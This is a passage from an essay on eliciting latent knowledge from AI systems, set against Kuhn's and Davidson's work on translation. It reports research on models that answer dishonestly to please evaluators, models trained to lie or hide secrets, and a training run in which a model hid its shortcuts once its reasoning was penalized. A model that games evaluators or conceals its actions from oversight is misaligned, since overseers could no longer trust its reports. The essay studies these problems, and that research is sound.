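In *The Road Since Structure*, Kuhn borrows an example from the linguist John Lyons. French has no word for exactly the floor coverings that English speakers call mats. Whenever "the cat sat on the mat" is true, some French sentence describes the same situation, using "tapis", "paillasson" or "carpette" depending on the kind of mat. But no single French sentence is true in all of those situations and no others.

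This is a smaller obstacle for a reporter than for a translator. A translator who has only the English sentence cannot tell which French word to choose, but someone who can see the floor can. The reporter is like the person who can see the floor, because it reads the predictor's internal state. It needs a true answer in each case, not one sentence that would be right in every case. Kuhn's translators also had to decide which aspects of the original to preserve, and he thought such decisions were not simply right or wrong. A reporter that answers ARC's blunt questions has to preserve only the truth. It fails if the predictor's state does not record a difference that the human words depend on. For instance, a predictor trained only on footage might never distinguish a diamond from a fake that will always look identical on camera.

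According to Kuhn, bilingual speakers must always remember which community they are talking to, because a statement made in one taxonomy can mislead people who use the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Feyerabend likewise allowed that one person may use both sets of concepts on different occasions, but not within the same argument.

### Davidson's objection

It is unclear how anyone could know that an untranslatable scheme of concepts existed, and Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that the idea of one makes no sense. He remarked that Kuhn was brilliant at using our post-revolutionary language to describe how things were before a revolution.

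Davidson's main argument concerns a language we could not translate at all. To treat an activity as speech, an observer has to credit the speaker with many detailed beliefs and intentions, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so without translating the speaker's words. Davidson also denies that we could recognize an untranslatable scheme by how well it fits experience. A theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory, so the alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable", and he argues that we do not understand truth independently of translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of that statement translates the quoted sentence into a language we know.

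Davidson also considers reaching an alien scheme through an intermediate language. In his example, we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian and not doing something else. The same question arises for any plan in which one AI system interprets another for human overseers.

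Davidson uses a different argument for partial failures of translation. We cannot interpret people's words without knowing what they believe, or learn what they believe without interpreting their words, so we have to begin by assuming that they are right about most things. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Suppose a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and admires the "yawl", which is a similar boat with its smaller mast in a different place. You would probably conclude that your friend uses the word differently, not that he misjudged the mast's position. Davidson concludes that no general principle can force us to attribute a disagreement to beliefs rather than concepts, and that we could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts or beliefs were radically different from ours.

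According to Kindi, Kuhn answered the charge that he had refuted himself by saying that he had learned the languages of the old theories rather than translated them. He had learned them with great difficulty, then conveyed what he understood as tactfully as he could. He thought his critics had taken for granted that everything learnable is also translatable. Kuhn and Davidson are fairly close on local failures of translation. Davidson grants that we can be clear about a breakdown if it is local enough, because successful translation around it makes it intelligible, and the later Kuhn claimed only local breakdowns.

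Davidson's argument is less reassuring about machines, because it concerns speakers and he tied having a conceptual scheme to having a language. The vault's predictor does not speak. Our evidence that its internal state carries information about the vault is that its forecasts succeed, and we could have that evidence without being able to translate any of the state. Kuhn separated concepts from speech. He suggested that his "lexical taxonomy" might better be called a conceptual scheme, meaning a way some mental module operates that must be in place before any beliefs are possible, and he supposed that animals have one too. A predictor could have a scheme in roughly this sense, and Davidson's argument would not show that we could read it.

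Charity is a risky way to interpret a model. The interpreter starts by matching a speaker's sentences to conditions that the interpreter believes hold. If overseers interpreted the predictor so as to maximize its agreement with them, they would take it to agree even about footage that had deceived them, which is how a human simulator behaves. Davidson does allow for errors that we can explain. In his example, the friend's good eyesight and clear view are reasons to trust him about the mast. Overseers could reason similarly about themselves. Where they know that the footage could mislead them and that the predictor has information they lack, they should expect it to disagree with them.

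### How working scientists correct each other

Kuhn's historians had only texts. Aristotle could not tell them that they had misunderstood "motion", so they could correct themselves only by noticing passages that still made no sense. Living colleagues can object, although they may take a while to notice the misunderstanding. Collins (2016), a sociologist, recalls in *The Notion of Incommensurability* writing a book about human action with the philosopher Martin Kusch. For months the two used "action" in different senses without realizing it, and could not understand why they couldn't get the book's foundations right. Once they noticed, they could translate one sense into the other. Collins thinks they would never have found the problem without spending hours together in front of the same whiteboard.

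People can also work together without resolving such differences. In *Image and Logic* (1997), a study of twentieth-century physics, the historian Peter Galison described "trading zones", where groups with different theories and practices cooperate on a limited set of matters. They can use an object as a medium of exchange even if it means something different to each group. They may also develop a pidgin, a reduced language for what they share, which can grow into a fuller creole. Collins accepts that trading zones exist but denies that they eliminate incommensurability, since people who cooperate may still see the world differently. He also says he has never come across a scientific pidgin in his own practice or fieldwork.

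He has more faith in what he calls interactional expertise, the ability to talk meaningfully about a practice without being able to carry it out. People acquire it by spending years in conversation with practitioners. A group may send one member to learn another group's language and act as an ambassador, or it may commission a piece of work and know nothing of the methods behind it. Commissioning is the closest to the position of the vault's overseers, who see a plan's predicted footage and cannot follow the plan. It suits clients who can judge the result for themselves, which the overseers sometimes cannot do.

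A trading zone is still an attractive model for ELK because overseers and a predictor would need common terms only for the diamond, the pedestal, the doors and a few other things. The rest of the predictor's ontology could remain foreign. But trading partners can each tell whether they received what they wanted, and they have a reason to object when they did not. Collins and Kusch both needed the book to make sense, so neither gained by letting a misunderstanding stand. Repairing their misunderstandings depended on this shared interest as much as on knowing each other's vocabulary.

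### A language model as a bilingual

In one respect, a language model starts much closer to us than rival scientists were to each other. Aristotle never read Newton, and no follower of Ptolemy had grown up with the Copernican sense of "planet", but a language model's training text includes writing from both sides of old disputes. The model learns by predicting human sentences, and to predict them well it has to track many of the distinctions that human words mark. Kuhn observed that physics students can't begin to learn "force" and "mass" until they have a large vocabulary for bodies, positions and speeds, which the model already has. He also thought the consequences of having a lexicon would be the same if it were innate or implanted by a skilled neurosurgeon, so nothing in his account rules out acquiring one by gradient descent.

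People can also correct a language model in conversation. If an answer misses the point of a question, the user can explain what they meant, and the next answer usually reflects the explanation. Priestley and Lavoisier's generation had to clear up such misunderstandings through years of argument. A predictor trained only on camera footage can't be corrected this way, and attaching a language model to it as a reporter would supply words without necessarily connecting them to the right parts of the predictor's state.

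Correction in the other direction, from model to overseer, is much weaker. If a model responds to an overseer's paraphrase with "that is not what I meant", the objection is another output of the system whose reliability is in doubt, and the same training shaped both the objection and the original answer. When Kusch told Collins that he meant something else by "action", Collins could take this as evidence of what Kusch meant, because nobody had trained Kusch to make the remarks that Collins would score highest.

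The model is also the only candidate for the role of bilingual speaker between itself and people, because no human has grown up with its internal categories. Kindi cites the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that someone who has acquired two first languages can identify what cannot be translated between them. She herself argues that fluent speakers can usually find a satisfactory translation, even though no manual or general rule would produce it, much as a good translator replaces one joke with another. Both views rely on a bilingual whose judgment other people have grounds to trust.

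A model's fluency is therefore weak evidence about where an answer came from. A historian of chemistry can competently explain, in Priestley's terms, that a candle went out because the air around it had become saturated with phlogiston, without believing any of it. Kuhn's bilinguals had to remember which community they were addressing. A model that tracks this too well will give human questioners the answer that humans would give, and training a model to predict human text directly rewards that ability. Interactional expertise raises a related difficulty, since people who have it can discuss a technique fluently without using it. The problem is worse because, as Collins reports, everybody working in a field may know that a published result is wrong although nothing in the papers shows it. Outsiders who rely on the literature are misled, and a model that repeated such a result would sound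 exactly like an expert.

### The impossibility theorem of 2026

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that even careful feedback on answers cannot guarantee that a fluent model will answer from its own conclusions. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. The variables include ordinary facts, the agent's decision, and a utility, which is the quantity that training rewards. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent has that information when it decides.

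In the running example, an AI receives a weather report with three measurements, such as temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Whether the sun was shining influences the measurements, but it is latent, meaning that neither the AI nor its developers observe it. The developers can use the report to reward correct answers about rainfall but not about sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to utility. A better instrument would add that arrow by letting them observe sunshine. Neptune was latent for every astronomer until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846.

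Friedl and colleagues distinguish truth from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent itself considers most probable. If *Y* is the variable in question and *x* is everything the agent observes, then the answer *y* is honest when

P_A(*Y* = *y* | *x*) ≥ P_A(*Y* = *y*′ | *x*) for every possible value *y*′,

where P_A is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99 per cent accuracy will sometimes make an honest call that is false. The two notions coincide for an agent whose observations determine the answer and whose model of the world is accurate enough. This looks encouraging, because it suggests that developers could train for honesty by rewarding true answers wherever they can check them.

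The difficulty arises when an evaluator is added to the diagram. The evaluator works out the answer from whatever information is available, and the agent earns 1 for matching the evaluator's answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent has seen signs of tampering that the evaluator has missed. It assigns a probability of 0.1 to the diamond being in the vault, but 0.95 to the evaluator concluding that it is. The answer "in the vault" then has an expected reward of 0.95, and the honest answer has 0.05. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can predict in this way, every agent that maximizes reward on the training cases is dishonest. They call such an agent an evaluation simulator, a slight generalization of the human simulator.

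Random mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. If the evaluator gives the wrong answer in a random 10 per cent of cases, and the agent is 90 per cent sure that the diamond is there, the chance that the evaluator will agree with "the diamond is there" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the honest answer still has the highest expected reward. The number of mistakes people make therefore matters less than whether the mistakes follow a pattern, as those caused by deceptive footage do.

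The main theorem assumes that the evaluator is always right on the training cases but would be wrong in some situation outside them. The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer in light of the evidence with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. On the training cases these answers are the same, so the same behaviour is optimal for both goals. An agent that has an accurate model of the world and pursues the second goal everywhere scores perfectly in training, but repeats the evaluator's error in the situation where the evaluator is wrong. If the training method does not favour one agent over another when both do equally well in training, it may produce this agent instead of an honest one.

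The theorem depends heavily on its definition of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might output either. Once the two agents have equal scores, it follows quickly from this definition that a dishonest agent is possible, but the theorem gives no probability for it. The theorem also does not cover a training method that favours honest agents for some other reason, such as their being simpler, as ARC hoped its penalty on complicated reporters would. The paper's title therefore suggests a stronger result than the paper contains. The theorem does rule out a guarantee based on the agent's answers alone. Friedl and colleagues leave open whether methods that examine a model's internal workings could provide better feedback, and propose this as future work.

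The theorem also shows that removing every mismatch between human and machine concepts would not be enough to solve ELK. Friedl and colleagues set ontology mismatch aside by assuming that the agent's model of the world contains the same variables as the true one, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. In Kuhn's terms, the agent and its developers already speak one language, yet the evaluation simulator remains possible. A mismatch makes the problem worse. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would even mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's own model of the world.

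The proof would apply equally to a human informant whose dispositions came entirely from rewards for answers. Real informants have other motives, which their questioners usually know something about. Economists and statisticians have also designed payments that make honesty the best strategy. A proper scoring rule, for example, pays forecasters most, on average, when they report the probabilities they actually believe. But calculating the payment requires knowing the true outcome, and the rule takes the forecaster's goals as given. In ELK, the true outcome may stay hidden, and training creates the agent's goals.

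### What experiments have recovered

Researchers have tested elicitation on models trained to give false answers or keep secrets. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to tell true statements from false ones, and tested whether the probes could still do this when the model's own output was wrong.

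It usually did, especially when the probe read the middle layers. The experimenters scored each method by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one. The best kind of probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap in this score between contexts where the model answered truthfully and contexts where it did not. On questions harder than any used to train the probe, it recovered 75 per cent. A separate method, which looked for unusual internal activity, flagged untruthful behaviour with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

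These results show that a model can keep a correct answer in its activations while outputting a different one, and that a method for reading those activations can carry over from easy questions to harder ones. The models were small by current standards, and fine-tuning had installed the errors shortly before the test. The experimenters also knew the right answers, so they could confirm that the probe was tracking the truth. ELK is hardest where nobody can confirm this. All the questions were in ordinary human terms, so a good score does not show that the probe would work when a model's ontology differs from the human one.

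In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One family, for example, gave replies that suited the user's gender but denied knowing it when asked directly. An auditor, itself a language model, then tried to guess the secret with the help of various techniques. Some techniques examined activations, but in most settings the most effective one needed no access to the model's internals. In that technique, the researchers wrote the opening words of a reply and let the model continue, and the continuation often revealed the secret.

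That success does not conflict with the impossibility theorem, which is about training an agent to be honest rather than questioning it afterwards. Questioning can work even if the agent is not honest in general. But the secrets were things like a user's gender, which have familiar names, and the auditor could recognize the right answer once it appeared. A continuation that revealed some regularity in the vault for which people had no concept might look like nonsense. Kuhn learned to treat nonsense in Aristotle as a clue, but he had whole books to test each new reading against.

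### Training pressure on what a model reports

In both experiments, researchers wanted the model to hide something. Training can have a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published on 13 October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who judged by the reasoning alone would have thought the penalty had worked.

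The case has the same structure as the theorem. A model can avoid a penalty on what it writes about shortcuts by taking fewer of them or by not mentioning them, and the penalty alone does not distinguish between the two. The result can be explained without a gap between human and machine concepts, since the model described its shortcuts in plain language before the penalty discouraged it. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

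Between scientists, "that is not what I meant" is useful because the speaker loses nothing by saying it. A colleague who was penalised for every unwelcome clarification would soon stop offering them, and the other side might take the silence for agreement. Google's result is also a reason to be careful with the remedy that Friedl and colleagues propose. If developers used readings of a model's internal state as training feedback, the model might learn to produce the rewarded readings without changing the behaviour they were meant to reveal. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some readings out of training and using them only as a check.

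## Learning new concepts from worked examples

A reading of a model's internal state can serve as a check only if somebody knows what the reading means. People can compare it with cases they already understand if it stands for something they have a word for, such as a diamond, but if it stands for a category they lack, they have to learn the category first. Science students learn new categories whenever they take up a new theory, and Kuhn thought they learn its concepts mainly from examples.

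### How students acquire a theory

Kuhn used the term "exemplar" for a solved problem or a pointed-out instance from which a learner picks up a concept without a definition. In his 1974 essay "Second Thoughts on Paradigms", he imagined a small boy walking through a zoo with his father. The father points out a swan. The boy later calls another bird a swan, and his father tells him it is a goose. After more attempts and corrections, the boy can name ducks, geese and swans about as well as his father, although neither has stated a rule about necks or beaks. In Kuhn's view, the boy has learned to see which birds resemble each other.

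Kuhn added that a computer could learn in the same way, and that he had begun such an experiment. His program turned each stimulus, a string of digits, into a point in a space where distance measured difference. Learning succeeded if the swans and the geese formed two tight groups with empty space between them. A new bird was then given the name of whichever group it fell into. Kuhn's theory of how scientists learn was therefore, from early on, also a theory of how machines might learn, and modern image classifiers work on much the same principle.

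Physics students learn from exemplars too. Kuhn noted that they often say they understood a chapter perfectly but can't solve the problems at the end of it. Newton's second law, *f* = *ma*, takes a different form in each problem. For a falling body it becomes *mg* = *m* d²*s*/d*t*², and for a pendulum *mg* sin *θ* = −*ml* d²*θ*/d*t*². Students who work through enough problems come to see a new situation as similar to one they have solved, and this is also how they learn what "force" and "mass" refer to.

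Physicists of one generation reliably learned the same concepts from worked examples because they had solved more or less the same problems and their teachers had marked the same mistakes. They were also similar learners. Any finite collection of birds can be grouped in many ways, and a boy learning to sort birds from his father arrives at his father's grouping partly because the same things look alike to both of them. Nothing guarantees this similarity between a person and a neural network. The person sees a few dozen examples and the network may have seen millions, and the two could classify every example the same way and still classify the next one differently.

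### Finding concepts in a chess program

Chess is a good domain for trying to teach people a machine's concepts because programs play better than any human and people have studied the game for centuries. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from its activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes an input. The overlap may be smaller in the later stages of such networks. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy from its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent from its deeper layers.

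Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and human players lack, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. People had already learned from AlphaZero's games. The study's preprint, *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), mentions AlphaZero's tendency to advance pawns at the edges of the board. But people studying the games could notice only what their own concepts let them describe, so Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's activations.

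Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction in the activations of one layer, written as a list of numbers *v*. A position's score is the sum of the products of *v* and the activations. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, and it finds a preferred line of play and many inferior ones. If a concept motivates the preferred line, positions along that line should score higher than positions along the inferior lines. For plans that avoid something, they should score lower. Schut and colleagues looked for the sparsest *v* that met these conditions. To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, they took the starting positions from games where two late versions, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

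This procedure yields many directions, some of which represent familiar ideas or fit only a single position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether each could be taught to another program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the directions. For the concepts that remained, 50 passes through a small set of examples brought the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

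Schut and colleagues next filtered for novelty. They ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network. In one late layer, the activations from human games spanned 7,857 independent directions and those from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269. They kept a concept only if directions taken from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than the same number taken from human games, which removed another 27.1 per cent. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. Passing the novelty test is only indirect evidence that a concept is new to people, because a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely comes up in games.

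### Teaching the grandmasters

The students were four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world title. Each received puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, and nobody told them which puzzles belonged together. In the first phase, they tried to find the best continuation. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but no explanation in words. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

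| Grandmaster (Schut and colleagues) | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) before and 24 of 51 (47 per cent) after. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

One concept illustrates what there was to learn. In its first puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice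 would lose. In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero prepared to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what these positions have in common. This fits Kuhn's account of learning from examples, since the boy in the zoological garden can't define a swan either. But the boy's father can keep testing him, and both can point at more birds. Two correct answers out of four are too few to show that the grandmaster had acquired AlphaZero's concept rather than a similar one that gives the same answer in those two positions.

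The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, so the usual formula applied to the 13 concepts gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be pure chance, but by a much smaller margin. Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because so few people play at this level.

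The lack of a control group for the grandmasters is a bigger problem. Schut and colleagues did have a control for the student program, which they also trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It learned less from those than from a concept's examples. But the concept's examples also made it better at random positions, so some of what it learned was not specific to the concept. The grandmasters may similarly have learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think it is less likely for players who routinely look for such moves. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so they could have tested this by giving each some puzzles from another's set.

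The result also covers only concepts that had passed the teaching test. The student in that test was an earlier version of AlphaZero, so it closely resembled its teacher. Many of the rejected directions were probably noise or old ideas, but the test would also have rejected any real concepts that were hard to teach, including any that humans may be unable to learn. The experiment therefore supports the claim that some of a machine's unfamiliar concepts can be taught to experts, but gives no estimate of how many.

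Chess also lacks the main difficulty of the vault case. Both players see the whole board, so the grandmaster could see everything that made AlphaZero's move good and only had to learn to notice it. If an overseer studied examples in which the predictor's activations registered a falsified camera feed, the footage might look exactly like genuine footage. In that case, the overseer couldn't learn to distinguish them by looking and would need examples that included other evidence, such as the inspector's findings.

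### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters had no words for the concepts they learned, which makes the concepts hard to discuss. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining words for them. Chess players who talk about a "fork" or a "pin" don't have to describe the arrangement of pieces each time, and they can combine the words in new sentences. A good new word is general enough to be used often and specific enough to be informative. "Doomscroll" succeeded by being both, while a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too specific to use often.

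The proposal is also meant to guard against wishful interpretation. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would rather call it "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. Such a label would have helped with the wolf classifier, because people who read its output as "wolf" had no reason to suspect that it meant snow.

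Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim consider the objection that people don't need new words because they can describe anything new by combining old ones. They concede that such a description may exist for any concept, but reply that it may be long and cumbersome, which stifles communication. This is a good argument for naming concepts that people use repeatedly, but it helps less with ELK. A new word shortens each sentence that uses it, though somebody still has to be trained to understand it. A name also doesn't make a direct translator any simpler, because the reporter still has to compute when the word applies.

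*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tests a way of adding words to a language model, which represents each word in its vocabulary by a list of numbers called an embedding. The experimenters added a new word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. They asked the model questions, each followed by a request for the kind of answer the new word named, and adjusted only the new word's embedding until the model's answers resembled a set of examples. Each new word had 2,100 training examples, based on 700 questions. The word had no definition, so the model learned its meaning entirely from the examples, as Kuhn's boy learned the meaning of "swan".

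They scored each new word by how far it moved the model from its default behaviour towards the behaviour in the training examples. Without the word for long answers, the model's answers averaged 778 words, while the training examples averaged 1,512. The new word closed 36 per cent of that gap, which corresponds to answers of about 1,040 words. The other six words closed nearly all of their gaps or slightly overshot.

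More surprisingly, the model could often describe what its new words meant, although nobody had trained it on descriptions. For example, it described the word for wrong answers as marking answers that lacked completeness, coherence or meaning. The experimenters tested such descriptions by putting them into the request in place of the new word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. They tested single synonyms that the model suggested, and longer descriptions that a stronger model compiled from the first model's replies to twelve questions.

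| Concept (Hewitt and colleagues) | Gap closed by new word (%) | By long description (%) | By best synonym (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Single sentences | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

The test checked whether a description had the right effect on a model, and some descriptions passed without making sense to people. In an informal trial, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the experimenters asked for a "lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different and larger model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only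 synonym, and a person who read it as an ordinary English word would have misunderstood it.

In most of these trials, people taught the machine. The experimenters chose flattery or brevity in advance, so they could recognize a good description of it. The word closest to a machine concept referred to answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma's answers met this standard in 67 per cent of cases when the prompt used the new word, compared with 28 per cent when it contained five examples instead. A word trained on examples can therefore pick out a property that people would struggle to define, at least for another model, though no person in the experiment had to learn it.

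All these words also describe kinds of answers, and the experimenters could see their effects in the text. To test a word for a pattern in how the vault's camera fails, they would instead have to check whether the description applied in the same cases as the internal state it was supposed to describe.

### Mathematics that machines found

Mathematicians in 2026 had to absorb a series of results that AI systems had produced, and they absorbed some of them within days. One was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that send each point of a space to another point by polynomial formulas. The conjecture was that if such a map is locally invertible, meaning that near any point, different inputs give different outputs, then it is invertible everywhere. On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions, which he had found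 with the company's model Fable. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that computer-checked versions appeared the same day.

Checking it takes little more than school algebra. The map is locally invertible everywhere, because its Jacobian determinant, which measures how it stretches volumes near a point, is always −2. But it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). Its third coordinate, for example, is 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*, which equals 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 at (1, −3/2, 13/2) and is also 0 at (0, 0, −1/4).

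Understanding why such a map exists took more work. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) pointed out that the determinant could have had well over a thousand non-constant terms, all of which cancel, while a general polynomial of the map's degree, seven, has only 120 coefficients to adjust. From the formulas alone, the example looks like a miracle. Others soon explained it geometrically, and Tao rewrote the explanation in more elementary terms.

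Tao's version starts with the map that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to give a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any of them could have come from the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors have the same product and the map is not invertible overall. It is locally invertible when the linear factor's root differs from both of the quadratic's roots, because those roots then stay distinct from it under small changes. The remaining task is to cut the construction down to three dimensions so that the result is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. There are essentially three ways to cut, and exactly one works. Tao verified this by calculation but wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. He had used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations.

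Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) did similar work on a larger proof. Their paper, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, presents a faster algorithm for deciding whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to *n*², and nobody had lowered the exponent for decades. The new algorithm lowers it to 1.9992. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the underlying algorithm and verified the main results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then worked to understand, simplify and strengthen the algorithm, and derived further consequences.

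The experts were unusually well prepared because they already had nearly all the concepts in the proof, much as a physics student who has solved the pendulum has most of what the next problem requires. The algorithm modifies one that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 for multiplying tables of numbers, and saves time by skipping steps that contribute only to entries nobody needs. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same idea with other algebraic identities and failed. Earlier researchers had also shown that a fast solution to this multiplication problem would speed up many other problems, although they had mostly used this as evidence that no fast solution existed.

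These results were easier to absorb than AlphaZero's concepts because they were written in human notation. People had posed the problems, so any answer had to be about polynomials or running times as mathematicians define them. A reader who misunderstood a step could find the mistake by trying to complete the proof. The grandmasters could test whether they had grasped AlphaZero's concept only by trying a few more puzzles. Readers can also check a proof without trusting whoever produced it, so they don't have to rely on a model's further output, which they would also have to interpret, to correct their misreadings.

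A proof can be checked well before people fully understand it. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted another central hypothesis of computer science, about how quickly a computer can tell whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together. The result comes with a formal proof in Lean. The website that hosts the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts". Mathematicians can rely on such a theorem while they continue to study it.

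People can also absorb a result without learning the concepts that produced it. Mathematicians can learn from Tao's explanation why the map works, but the explanation is not evidence of how Fable represented the problem when it helped find the map, and Fable may have represented it quite differently. Mathematicians can ignore this because the theorem is true either way. The vault's overseers could also ignore it whenever a reporter gave them something they could check, such as the location of a software flaw and a way to trigger it. If the reporter said only that the camera image was false, they would have to rely on the internal state behind that report.

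## Matching two systems of concepts by their structure

The internal state behind a model's report has no label, but its relations to the network's other states might show what it represents. Someone with a railway map of Europe without names could probably still find Paris from the pattern of lines. Optimists about ontology mismatch hope to identify a model's concepts in a similar way. They can point to the history of physics, where the structure of old theories has often survived after physicists stopped believing in the things those theories described.

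### What survives a change of theory

In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a glass surface reflects. He thought light was a vibration in an elastic ether that filled all of space. For light that vibrates at right angles to the plane of the incoming and reflected rays, he found that the strengths of the reflected and incoming vibrations are, apart from sign, in the ratio

sin(*i* − *r*) / sin(*i* + *r*),

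where *i* is the angle at which the light arrives and *r* the angle at which it continues inside the glass, both measured from the perpendicular. James Clerk Maxwell's theory later replaced vibrations of matter with changes in electric and magnetic fields, and physicists eventually gave up the ether altogether. Fresnel's formula follows from Maxwell's equations unchanged.

The philosopher John Worrall used this case in 1989 to defend structural realism, the view that successful theories are right about how things are related even when they are wrong about what the things are. He admitted that the case was unusually neat. More often, the old equation survives only as an approximation that becomes exact in some limit. In relativity, for example, a body of mass *m* and speed *v* has kinetic energy

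½*mv*² + ⅜*mv*⁴/*c*² + …,

where *c* is the speed of light. The first term is Newton's formula. For a spacecraft travelling at 10 kilometres per second, the other terms add less than one part in a billion.

Kuhn denied that deriving Newton's equations as an approximation of Einstein's recovers Newton's theory, because "mass" in the derived equations still means what Einstein meant by it. A reporter, however, would need only the answers to agree.

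A more serious difficulty is that some limits are not smooth. Ray optics is the limit of wave optics as the wavelength shrinks to zero, but the two theories give different results for the bright curve that a glass of water casts on a sunlit table. Ray optics predicts infinitely bright light on that curve, while wave optics predicts a finite brightness and surrounding fringes that crowd closer together as the wavelength shrinks. The philosopher Robert Batterman has argued that explaining such patterns takes concepts from both theories. In a related case, mathematicians had to rewrite Newton's theory of gravity as a geometry of space and time before they could say precisely how it is a limit of Einstein's. An old theory's concepts therefore do not always reappear intact in the new one. But ray optics fails only in certain places, and lens designers can use it almost everywhere else. These problems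 with limits matter more for translating a whole theory than for finding out whether a diamond is on its pedestal.

### Newman's objection

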